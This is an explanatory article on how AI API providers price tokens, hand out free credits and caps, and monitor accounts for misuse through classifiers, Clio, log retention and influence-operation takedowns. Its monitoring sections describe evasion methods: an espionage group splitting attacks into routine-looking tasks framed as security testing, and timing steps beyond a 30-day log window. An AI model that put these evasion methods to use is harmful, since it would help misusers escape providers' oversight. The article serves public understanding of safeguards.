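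Providers use the idle time to serve other customers. With batching, the server runs many requests together, so each pass through the weights produces one token for each request. (This is different from the batch discount, though having many requests that can wait makes it easier for a provider to fill its batches.) If 100 requests share a pass, the time spent fetching weights per token falls by a factor of 100. This is how output can cost five times as much as input rather than 150 times. Batching also helps explain fast mode, since one way to speed up a reply is to share the chips among fewer customers.

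Long prompts reduce the number of requests that can be batched together. To generate each new token, the model uses stored results for all the earlier tokens, and these take up memory that could have held other customers' requests. Prompt caching keeps the same kind of results between requests. Cache reads can be so cheap because they skip nearly all the arithmetic. Cache writes cost more than ordinary input, presumably because the results take up storage.

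Engineering alone doesn't determine the ratio between output and input prices. OpenAI still listed many of its old models in September 2026, and the ratio varied widely across its list. Davinci-002, a successor to one of the GPT-3 models, cost $2 for either kind of token. Output cost twice as much as input on GPT-4, four times as much on GPT-4o, eight times on GPT-5 and six times on GPT-5.5. It seems unlikely that the relative cost of producing output rose and fell so neatly, and round multiples are also easier to sell.

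### Did GPT-3's prices follow size?

OpenAI sold GPT-3 in four sizes, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, but didn't say how large each one was. EleutherAI, a group of open-source AI researchers, ran the four models through standard language tests and compared the scores with those in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which covered models of known size. The scores matched those of the models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights, respectively. On one test, for example, Davinci scored 80.4%, compared with 81.0% for the paper's 175-billion-weight model. EleutherAI called the match suggestive but not ironclad.

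The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds* gives the prices before and after 1 September 2022. Here they are per million tokens, with input and output at the same rate:

| Model | Estimated weights | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 350 million | $0.80 | $0.40 |
| Babbage | 1.3 billion | $1.20 | $0.50 |
| Curie | 6.7 billion | $6.00 | $2.00 |
| Davinci | 175 billion | $60.00 | $20.00 |

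Larger models cost more, but prices rose much more slowly than size. Davinci was about 500 times as large as Ada and cost 75 times as much before the price cut, so doubling the size raised the price by about 60% on average. The increase varied between models. Curie was about five times as large as Babbage and cost five times as much, as expected from the operation count. Davinci was 26 times as large as Curie but cost only ten times as much.

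One possible reason is that every request has costs that don't depend on the model's size, such as network traffic, content checks and customer support. For a model as small as Ada, these could easily exceed the cost of inference. OpenAI may also have accepted a thinner margin on Davinci to win customers for its best model. It didn't publish its costs, so we can't tell from the prices which explanation is right. After the price cut, Davinci cost only 50 times as much as Ada, although none of the models had changed size.

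### Why price now says little about size

Since GPT-3, many developers have moved from dense models to mixture-of-experts models. Parts of such a model are divided into many blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so the number of operations depends on the weights used per token and not on the total. A model with a trillion weights that uses 50 billion per token needs about 100 billion operations per token, less than a third of what GPT-3 needs, although it is almost six times as large. The provider still has to keep all the weights in memory, so total size does affect cost, but heavy traffic spreads that cost over many requests.

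A model's price depends as much on how efficiently the provider runs it as on its design. On 30 July 2026, for example, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% without changing the model. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) credits years of improvements in how the company builds and serves its models. Some recent improvements came from another model in the family, GPT-5.6 Sol, which rewrote the low-level code that runs on the chips and cut serving costs by 20%. Its experiments also made token generation over 15% more efficient.

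Those two gains together would save only about 30%, and OpenAI doesn't break down the rest. The price may reflect earlier savings that OpenAI hadn't yet passed on, a smaller margin, or a wish to fill capacity. Any of these would make the price a poor guide to the model's size.

Prices also depend on the buyer. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI sells only to vetted security customers, costs $20 for input and $100 for output, twice the price of GPT-6 Astra. Google, however, charges the same for the cybersecurity version of Gemini 4 Neon as for the ordinary one. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-6 Rosalind, a life-sciences model, from $15 for input and $75 for output to $10 and $50 between two versions of its autumn 2026 price list.

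OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their current flagship models, so nobody outside those companies can repeat EleutherAI's comparison on them. Astra costs a hundred times as much as Luna and is probably a larger model, but the price doesn't show by how much.

### How prices have moved

The September 2022 price cut set a pattern for later ones. OpenAI said it had made the models much more efficient to run. The Decoder also pointed to competition. By then OpenAI had several rivals, and one offered BLOOM, an open-weight model about as large as Davinci, for $40 per million tokens while OpenAI still charged $60. Both explanations are plausible and compatible, since greater efficiency lowers OpenAI's costs and competition pressures it to lower its prices.

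Since then, the price of OpenAI's best general model has fallen and risen again. On the September 2026 price list, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 costs $30 for input and $60 for output. GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, costs $10 and $30, and the first version of GPT-4o, from May 2024, costs $5 and $15. GPT-5 costs $1.25 and $10. Prices then rose to $1.75 and $14 for GPT-5.2, $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5, and $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, whose input rate is eight times GPT-5's. OpenAI cut Astra's rates by a fifth when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026), but they were still well above GPT-5's.

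Anthropic's prices look similar. Opus prices fell from $15 and $75 for Opus 4 to $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5, but the company also introduced the Fable models above them, at $10 and $50.

Prices for the cheapest models have fallen quickly. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the old and new rates for the GPT-5.6 models. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 for input and $6 for output to $0.20 and $1.20. On 22 September it replaced that model with GPT-6 Luna, which cost $0.10 and $0.50 and scored better on benchmarks, according to Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. In under two months, the output price of OpenAI's cheapest current model had fallen by a factor of twelve, while the middle model, Sol, had gone from $5 and $30 to $2 and $10.

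These two trends are compatible because the price of a given level of ability has fallen steeply, while the price of the best model available depends on how much developers choose to spend on it and what customers will pay. OpenAI estimated in July that GPT-5.6 Luna could match the frontier models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task. OpenAI chose that comparison and published it while announcing its own price cut, but list prices, which don't depend on benchmarks, also show a large drop. GPT-6 Luna's input rate is one three-hundredth of GPT-4's, and its output rate is less than a hundredth.

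A bill can also change while the headline rates stay the same. eesel AI found that when Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the input and output rates but cut the price of cache reads from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. For the handbook assistant, this would reduce the cost of a request by only 8%. An agent on a long task would save far more because it constantly rereads its history. If it read a million tokens from the cache, processed 10,000 new input tokens and wrote 5,000, the cost would fall from $1.35 to $0.60.

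Some prices rise. Google returned half of customers' spending on Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon as credits until 30 November 2026, so the effective price doubled the next day. The rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on 1 January 2027, when its introductory price ends, and Google will start charging for Gemini 4 cache writes on 12 January. A business that bases its own prices on a provider's introductory rate takes a risk, because it can't keep running the model elsewhere at the old price.

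### Cost per token or cost per task?

Providers increasingly argue that customers should compare the cost per finished task instead of the cost per token. OpenAI made this argument when it launched GPT-6 Astra, saying that the model needed fewer tokens and fewer retries than others. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this comparison because Astra's tokens cost more than twice as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

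At September's rates, Astra would cost less than GPT-5.6 Sol on a task only if it used less than 40% as many tokens, assuming a similar mix of input and output. That is possible, since a weaker model may take more steps or have to restart, but prices alone don't show whether it happens.

The software around the model also affects the cost. Willison gives two costs for running GPT-6 Astra, at the same token prices, on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles. With the standard setup, it scored 62.7% and cost $26,000. With OpenAI's own setup, which kept the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, it scored 99.9% and cost $19,000.

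A low-priced model can also cost less per task. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Luna beat Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at an estimated cost per task almost 99% lower. OpenAI also suggests splitting jobs so that an expensive model plans a change to a program and a cheap one writes it.

What the argument often leaves out is the cost of finding out whether a task has succeeded. If attempts are independent, the expected cost of one success is:

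cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

Suppose, using invented success rates, that Astra completes a task 90% of the time at $0.39 per attempt, and Luna completes it 10% of the time at $0.0039. If a program can check the results for free, each success costs about 43 cents with Astra and 4 cents with Luna, so Luna is cheaper even though it usually fails. If a person spends a dollar's worth of time checking each attempt, each success costs $1.54 with Astra and $10.04 with Luna. An expensive model is therefore easiest to justify where mistakes are hard to spot. This is true of much professional work, but not of code with good automatic tests.

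Token prices alone can mislead, but the customer knows them in advance. Cost per task depends on the task, the effort setting, the surrounding software and luck, so an average from someone else's benchmark may not carry over. Customers can only measure it by running their own work through several models, which takes time and has to be repeated when the models change. For simple jobs with short answers, such as sorting a million emails into categories, measuring cost this way is hardly worthwhile. Every model will process about the same number of input tokens and output one word, so among the models that sort accurately enough, the one with the lowest token prices will usually be the cheapest.

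## Who pays for free credits and free tiers?

A free request uses the same chips as a paid one, so somebody has to pay for it. At first the provider does, with money from investors or paying customers, and it hopes to get something back. Free use takes four main forms. A trial credit costs the provider a small, fixed sum and may win it a customer. A standing free tier keeps people building on the provider's models and often supplies it with data. Some providers give free tokens to customers who agree to share their prompts and replies. Providers also give grants to researchers, who may find flaws in the models, and to start-ups, which may grow into large customers.

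### Trial credits

The $18 that OpenAI gave new accounts in 2022 expired after three months. Willison expected each query to cost less than ten cents, so the credit was enough for at least 180 of them. How much text it bought depended on the model. The table compares GPT-3's rates before the September 2022 price cut with rates from late 2026, assuming four input tokens for every output token:

| Model | Average price per million tokens | Tokens for $18 |
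|---|---|---|
| Davinci, before the cut | $60.00 | 300,000 |
| Ada, before the cut | $0.80 | 22.5 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $14.40 | 1.25 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.18 | 100 million |

The same sum now buys about four times as many tokens on either the flagship or the cheap model, but requests also use more tokens. On GPT-6.2 Astra, $18 would pay for about 60 questions to the handbook assistant described earlier, compared with about 4,600 on Luna.

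Users' posts on OpenAI's developer forum suggest that the company reduced its free trial credits and later ended them. In *How can I get Free Trial Credits?*, a user whose $18 credit had expired reports getting $5 on a later account. In *Didn't receive any free trial credits?*, another user noticed that a help page no longer mentioned trial credits and suggested that OpenAI had quietly ended them. Anthropic still gives new users "a small amount of free credits" but doesn't publish the figure, and businesses can ask its sales team about longer trials.

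Even a small credit lets a customer try a model on their own work before paying for it.

### Google's free tier

A person can use Google's API for free with an active project and no billing account. Google shows the limits for each model only inside AI Studio, and says they aren't guaranteed. *Google AI Studio*, a third-party guide, listed these in April 2026:

| Model | Free requests per day | Free requests per minute |
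|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 500 | 15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14,400 | 30 |

Twenty requests a day are enough to try out an idea but not to run a chatbot for customers. Gemma's allowance averages one request every six seconds over a full day. Gemma is an open-weight model, so people could also run it without Google.

The free allowance can shrink. In a Google forum post titled *Clarification on Gemini API free-tier quota reduction and paid-tier stability*, a user complained that the number of free requests had dropped significantly and asked whether the change was permanent.

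Providers can also benefit from free users' data. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google may use prompts and replies from unpaid services to improve its products and machine-learning technology, and human reviewers may read and annotate them. Google first disconnects the text from the user's account, API key and project. A name or medical history written in a prompt can still identify someone, and Google tells users not to submit sensitive, confidential or personal information. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, found that the version dated 23 March 2026 still contained the clause about disconnecting data.

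But in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, Google applies its rules for paid services even to free use, so it doesn't use the prompts to improve its products. Google therefore gets something besides data from the free tier, since otherwise it would have little reason to offer it there. Most likely it wants developers to get used to Gemini before they have a budget. However, the 2024 terms required developers to use the paid service for applications offered to users in those countries.

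### Free tokens in return for data

OpenAI doesn't train on API customers' text by default, but it gives some customers free tokens for sharing it. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, eligible customers on higher usage tiers get up to a million free tokens a day on a group of larger models and up to ten million on a group of smaller ones. The limits for the two lowest paid tiers are a quarter of that. The group of larger models includes GPT-5.6 Sol but none of the GPT-6 models.

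With four input tokens for every output token, a million tokens cost $10 on GPT-5.5, which is in the larger group, and ten million cost $4 on GPT-5.6 Luna, which is in the smaller group. A customer who used the full allowance every day would save $14 a day, or about $5,100 a year. On the lower tiers, the customer would save $3.50 a day. These are list prices, and the tokens presumably cost OpenAI less.

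OpenAI's free daily tokens are effectively a discount for paying customers, because an account needs a positive balance to use them. If a request would take the day's total over the allowance, OpenAI bills the whole request. A customer with 250,000 free tokens a day who sends requests of 100,000 tokens each gets two for free and pays for the third in full. The count resets at midnight UTC.

OpenAI uses the shared text to study how people use its models, measure their quality, and evaluate and train new ones. It also runs up to seven evaluations a week for free if the customer shares them. An evaluation is a set of test tasks with a way of grading the answers, so OpenAI can probably learn more from it about what customers want than from ordinary traffic. Customers who share data for one kind of fine-tuning pay less to run the resulting model.

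OpenAI introduced the free tokens in December 2024 and planned to end them on 30 April 2025, but extended the offer (OpenAI's *Good News! Extended*). The company promises 30 days' notice before ending the offer.

Much of the text that a customer shares with OpenAI may come from other people. A shop that shares its chatbot traffic in exchange for free tokens gives OpenAI its shoppers' questions. OpenAI requires the shop to confirm that it has permission to share the data, and tells it to leave out anything sensitive, confidential or proprietary. But the shop can't control what shoppers type, and shoppers may never learn that their questions are shared. An employee testing prompts on made-up examples gives up very little by comparison.

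### Grants for researchers

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives up to $1,000 in API credits for work on topics such as alignment, fairness, misuse and AI's effects on society. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and is especially interested in applicants with little money or institutional support. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the credits last 12 months, and a researcher who moves to another university can't take them along.

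At the token mix used above, $1,000 buys about 69 million tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra, which is plenty for a careful study with short prompts but doesn't go far on long tasks. Willison reported two GPT-6 Astra runs on ARC-AGI, and the cheaper one cost $19,000, so a $1,000 grant would have covered about a twentieth of it.

The program also lets OpenAI choose which outside studies of its models to support. Grant holders must follow the ordinary usage policies, which is awkward for people who study misuse. The FAQ directs researchers who think their work got them banned to the normal appeals process. Research done under these terms can still be worthwhile, but a field that depended on such grants would have trouble investigating a provider that didn't want to be investigated.

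A much larger offer covers the chat app rather than the API. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academics free access to its most advanced ChatGPT models through 2027, and each can invite four colleagues, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026).

### Grants for start-ups

Start-ups can get far more than researchers. In October 2026, Anthropic offered them a free year of its Team subscription and $1,000 in credits (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic is offering startups a free year of Claude Team*). By mid-November the program was full, and Anthropic had turned away applicants it was still reviewing. Anthropic's *Claude Startups* says that members may get up to $100,000 more through their venture capital investors. Other partners also give out credits, including the Canadian AI institute Amii, whose *Claude for Startups Program* offers up to $30,000 to companies in two of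 its courses.

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that some start-ups had collected over $3 million in computing and token credits from several companies, about the size of the median American seed round. 凤凰网科技's *美AI巨头为抢客户大打价格战* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, says founders used competing offers to bargain for better terms, and some put off raising money. The AI companies hoped to win start-ups early and become indispensable as the start-ups grew. OpenAI and Anthropic made these offers while under pressure to improve their profit margins before going public, so for now their investors are paying much of the cost of the credits.

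In May 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered $2 million in API tokens to every company in the current batch at Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator, in exchange for future shares. The Daily Star's *Altman offers $2 million in AI credits to Y Combinator startups* puts the number of companies at about 169, so the tokens would be worth about $338 million in total at list prices. The deal uses an uncapped SAFE, a contract that turns an investment into shares at a later funding round without setting a maximum valuation in advance. The $2 million would become roughly 5% of a company valued at $40 million in that round, or 2% of one valued at $100 million.

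The founders and their other shareholders pay for these tokens by giving up part of the company. OpenAI pays only what the tokens cost it to produce. If that were half the list price, it would get $2 million of shares for $1 million of computing. Konduparty reports that critics worried about dilution, founders' control and dependence on OpenAI. A start-up can't pay salaries with tokens, so they are a good substitute for cash only if it would have spent the cash on OpenAI's models anyway.

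### Spending limits and usage tiers

New customers face low limits whether or not they have free credits. In 2022, OpenAI already gave new accounts an initial spending limit and raised it as they built a track record, according to Pandey, in *OpenAI Slashes its Prices by 50%*. All three large providers now sort accounts into tiers. The table combines OpenAI's *Rate limits* and Anthropic's *Rate limits*, both from November 2026, with Google's limits from July:

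| Provider | Lowest paid tier | Next tier | Highest standard tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $500 a month, after buying $5 of credit | $5,000, after buying $100 in total | $200,000, after buying $500 in total |
| Anthropic | $500 a month | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Google | $250, after linking a billing account | $2,000, after paying $100 and waiting 3 days | $20,000 to over $100,000, after paying $1,000 and waiting 30 days |

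OpenAI also has a "Free" tier with a cap of $100 a month, but an account still needs credit to use the models. Anthropic may start a new account on an Evaluation tier with limits below those in the table, which it describes as part of preventing fraud and abuse. It raises an account's limits based on usage history and standing, and Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* says that a deposit won't speed this up. OpenAI bases its tiers only on purchases, so a new customer with $500 can qualify for the highest tier without a waiting period.

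Most customers can't run up a large unpaid bill because they pay in advance. According to OpenAI's *What is prepaid billing?*, the minimum purchase is $5 and the maximum balance depends on the account's history. Service stops when the balance reaches zero. The provider can still lose money if a thief buys credits with a stolen card and uses them before the card's owner disputes the payment. Spending caps matter more when customers pay after use. Anthropic bills customers of Claude Platform on AWS this way, starting them with a $500 cap that it can raise as they pay their invoices. A customer who never pays can therefore run up at most $500 in the first month.

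Caps also protect honest customers from a stolen key or a runaway program. Google may limit accounts on its lowest paid tier to $10 of spending in any ten minutes, so a thief would need over four hours to reach the $250 cap.

A dollar cap gives less protection against misuse whenever prices fall. At Davinci's old rate, $500 bought about 8 million tokens. On GPT-6 Luna it buys a billion output tokens, or roughly 750 million words, and OpenAI's rate limit would let a new paying customer generate that many in under nine hours. The cap still restricts how much an unknown account can get from an expensive model (12.5 million output tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra), for instance to train a copy. It does little to limit spam from a cheap model, and it can't prevent a single dangerous answer, which might cost a few cents.

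### Phone and card checks

Someone who opens ten accounts gets ten trial credits and ten spending caps unless the provider can link the accounts. OpenAI no longer requires a phone number to use ChatGPT, but it does require one before a customer creates their first API key (OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*). One number can verify up to three accounts (OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number*). On the lowest paid tier, where each account is capped at $500 a month, those three accounts could spend $1,500 a month.

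The forum user who got the $5 credit had first tried a new email address with the old phone number and received nothing. They then used a new number and another email address, and received the credit. Phone checks make each extra account harder to open, which deters someone who wants a few more dollars of credit more than it deters someone running a profitable scam.

A researcher with an OpenAI grant who wants to leave the free tier must also register a payment method, and OpenAI places a temporary $5 hold on the card to verify it. The grant still covers the usage, but the requirement can shut out students without a suitable card, who may be the kind of researchers the program is meant to help.

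### When the credits run out

Free credits nearly always expire. Since October 2026, Anthropic has included monthly API credits in its Max, Ultra and Team subscriptions, and unused credits expire at the end of the billing cycle, according to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*. Even credits bought from OpenAI or Anthropic expire after a year, with no refund.

The end of a trial is a minor nuisance for someone learning to use a model, but it is more serious for a business with end users. A start-up that has a $30,000 grant and uses $5,000 of tokens a month must start paying for them itself after six months. By then it may have written its prompts and tests around one company's models. Claude Startups credits work only on Anthropic's own API, not through AWS or Google Cloud, so the start-up can't use them to prepare for a move to another provider's models.

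A start-up with credits from several providers can test its product on each before choosing one. But it should calculate its costs at list prices from the beginning. If customers will pay only $3 a month for a product that uses $5 of tokens, credits postpone the loss, and each new customer makes them run out sooner.

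## What can providers see, and how do they find misuse?

A spending cap limits how much an account can do, but the provider has to examine the text to learn what the account is doing. On an ordinary API account, the provider can see every prompt and reply, including the customer's system prompt, along with each request's API key, time and IP address. It can't see what anyone does with a reply, and it often knows very little about the person who asked.

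To find misuse, providers run classifiers on each request as it comes in. They also store a copy for a while, and automated systems compare requests across sessions and accounts. People then read some of what the systems flag and decide whether to warn the customer, suspend the account or tell the authorities.

### From one request to a suspended account

Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models and can run several on a conversation at once, each looking for a different kind of harm. Classifiers are best at detecting text that is harmful in any context, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, and worse at detecting harmful requests that honest users would word the same way. For example, someone who asks for weaknesses in a login page may own the page or may be planning to break in.

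Misuse is also rare, so most flags are wrong. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten requests in every million are misuse, and a classifier flags 95% of those and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will flag nine or ten harmful requests and about a thousand harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Any search for something rare has this problem. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but let more misuse through.

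A provider needs records to investigate a flag later. OpenAI by default keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these can include prompts, replies and the classifiers' results. A provider that discovers a new kind of scam can then search the past month's logs for other accounts doing the same thing. Some customers have zero data retention, an agreement that the provider doesn't store their prompts and replies after processing them, so the provider usually has nothing to search for those customers.

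Stored records also let the provider combine weak evidence. Suppose a certain question about network security is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from a security worker. One such question doubles the odds that an account belongs to an attacker. Twenty would multiply them by 2²⁰, or about a million, if each counted as independent evidence. An account that started with odds of 1 to 100,000 would end up at about 10 to 1. In practice the gain is much smaller, because a security worker who asks one of these questions will probably ask the others too. Combining records therefore works better when the provider also uses signs unrelated to the subject of the questions, such as several new accounts sending nearly identical prompts.

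A human reviewer can read the whole conversation and sometimes recognize what a classifier can't, such as that the poisoner is a character in a novel. But review is slow, and users may hate it, as AI Dungeon's players did when they learned that Latitude's staff could read their private stories. Reviewers also see only the cases that a system flags or someone outside reports.

Providers can respond to misuse with measures narrower than a ban. Anthropic built an option to disable a single tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. It also pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards and has a rapid-response procedure for new workarounds, according to its 2025 safeguards report. A banned user can open another account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that had come back.

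### Moderation tools and Clio

Customers can themselves screen prompts before they reach the model, or replies before an end user sees them. OpenAI offers a free moderation service for this. The customer's software sends text or an image and gets back a score for each of several categories, such as hate, harassment, self-harm and violence. The customer decides what to do with the scores, and OpenAI keeps no logs of the checks. Because the service scores each item separately, it would probably flag a threat but miss a fraud spread over many polite messages. It is especially useful to customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

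Providers also study usage in bulk. In December 2024 Anthropic published a system called Clio, which shows its staff what people use Claude for without having them read conversations. A Claude model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. Analysts see only groups with enough users. In a test on artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

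Clio can find misuse that no single conversation reveals. In September 2024 Anthropic used it to identify a network of accounts writing search-engine spam with similar prompts. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but together they showed coordinated abuse, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Authorised staff have to trace a group of conversations back to its accounts to act on a finding like this, which gives up some privacy. Clio also can't replace checks on individual requests, because it only shows groups that meet a minimum size and so misses a lone user with an unusual and dangerous question.

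### What monitoring has found

OpenAI exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The two most recent appear in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from 8 October 2026.

The first was a Russian campaign that mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators ran a fake research organisation there, the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently thought the work was genuine. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. But they mostly used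 it for office work, writing reports to their superiors.

In one of those reports, the operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet said one such event had taken place, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entry. OpenAI rated the operation's reach 5 on a scale of 1 to 6, the highest rating it had given.

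The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and draft pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles, published or republished in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. It gave the articles a rating of 4 for reach and the operators' social media comments, which got few likes or replies, a rating of 2.

Both groups connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The Russians wrote mostly in Russian and the Iranians mostly in Persian, and the Russians' reports explained their campaign in detail. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut had helped get the Russians caught. But OpenAI couldn't assume the reports were accurate, because the operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. Neither NPR nor Antoniuk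 says how many accounts OpenAI banned or what first drew its attention.

OpenAI's other cases from 2026 look similar:

- In February it described a cluster of accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network. The accounts produced posts for Rybar and apparently for many accounts with no open connection to it (OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026)).
- In June it described two clusters that probably came from China, in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The users of one wrote in Simplified Chinese and made comments and cartoons attacking American technology policy and tariffs.
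- In August it banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel (OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026)).

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to target about 30 organisations and broke into a few. The group split the attack into small technical tasks and told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing, so each request looked routine. Over about ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and warned the targets.

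The attacks have since become faster, and a reviewer who reads flags the next morning would be too late for some of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. CyberScoop reports that in one breach linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters, the attackers collected over 2,100 access tokens for Microsoft's cloud from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In another, they went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

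These reports show that monitoring finds real misuse, but not how much it misses, because providers count only what they detect. If OpenAI catches 90% of the influence operations that use its models, its 30 cases mean that it missed about three, but the same 30 cases would mean that it missed 270 if it catches only 10%. The published cases also overrepresent careless operators. A group that kept its internal reports out of ChatGPT and used it only to correct grammar would have given OpenAI much less to find.

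### Hidden users and stolen keys

The influence cases came from ChatGPT, where people hold their own accounts. If a scammer uses a shop's chatbot instead, the requests reach the provider under the shop's key, mixed in with thousands of others. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers attach a scrambled identifier for each end user, so the provider can link one person's requests without learning their name. This works only if the customer sends the identifiers and makes it hard for people to get new ones.

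Resale further limits what providers can see. A gateway may mix requests from many businesses in one account, and Anthropic can't monitor Claude traffic on Amazon's or Google's cloud in the same way as traffic on its own API. If an attacker splits the work between clouds, or between Claude and ChatGPT, each company sees only part of it. OpenAI said in its 2025 report that it was disrupting more and more operators who seemed to use several companies' models.

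Misuse of stolen keys is even harder to detect. A thief with a company's API key gets the company's spending cap, its good reputation and sometimes its access to restricted models. Each request is sent under the company's name and may look ordinary on its own. The provider can notice if the account suddenly sends far more requests, or sends them from a new place or on a new subject, but it needs some record of the account's normal activity.

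### Thirty days of logs

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it responded to problems like these by keeping all prompts and replies from those models for at least 30 days, whichever cloud the customer used. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the same rule to their successors, including Fable 5.2. A company with a zero-data-retention arrangement can keep it for older models, but only in workspaces without access to the new ones.

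An ordinary OpenAI customer would already have been used to 30 days of logs. The rule mattered to customers whose contracts promised zero retention, many of them in finance, health care and law. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the change would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

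Anthropic justified the rule by saying that the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts. Channel Insider quotes an example in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system can't connect the two conversations if it deletes each one after checking it. Anthropic said it had also seen attackers use credentials stolen from its business customers. These are good reasons to store some data, and the espionage case supports them.

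These reasons give less support to 30 days in particular. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued only for "a meaningful period of time". An attacker who knew that the provider compared requests within a 30-day window could take one step every 31 days, so a five-step attack would take about four months. A state might wait that long, but few attackers would, especially when others finish in hours.

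Many customers accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. A bank that gives a new company custody of its data may have to notify its own customers, change contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Other rules limit who may read privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers aren't among the people allowed. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that even Microsoft, which sells Claude through its cloud, restricted its own staff's use of the models.

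### The New York Times order

Customers had also recently seen a provider forced to keep logs that it had promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence and feared that users who had got around its paywall would delete their chats. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted.

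The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API customers. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers with zero data retention, whose text OpenAI didn't store. OpenAI called the order a privacy nightmare and appealed, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, and in October Wang approved an agreement that lifted the order. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving logs from certain accounts that the news organisations had identified. In a separate ruling in January 2026, Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

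For four and a half months, OpenAI API customers who had relied on deletion after 30 days didn't get it because of a court order in a lawsuit between other parties. Anthropic's 30-day rule also has an exception for legal requirements, so a similar order could make it keep data longer.

### Moving the logs to the customer

On 19 August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to keep offering zero data retention for its strongest models. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. Both companies still want to compare requests over time, but they let the customer hold the records.

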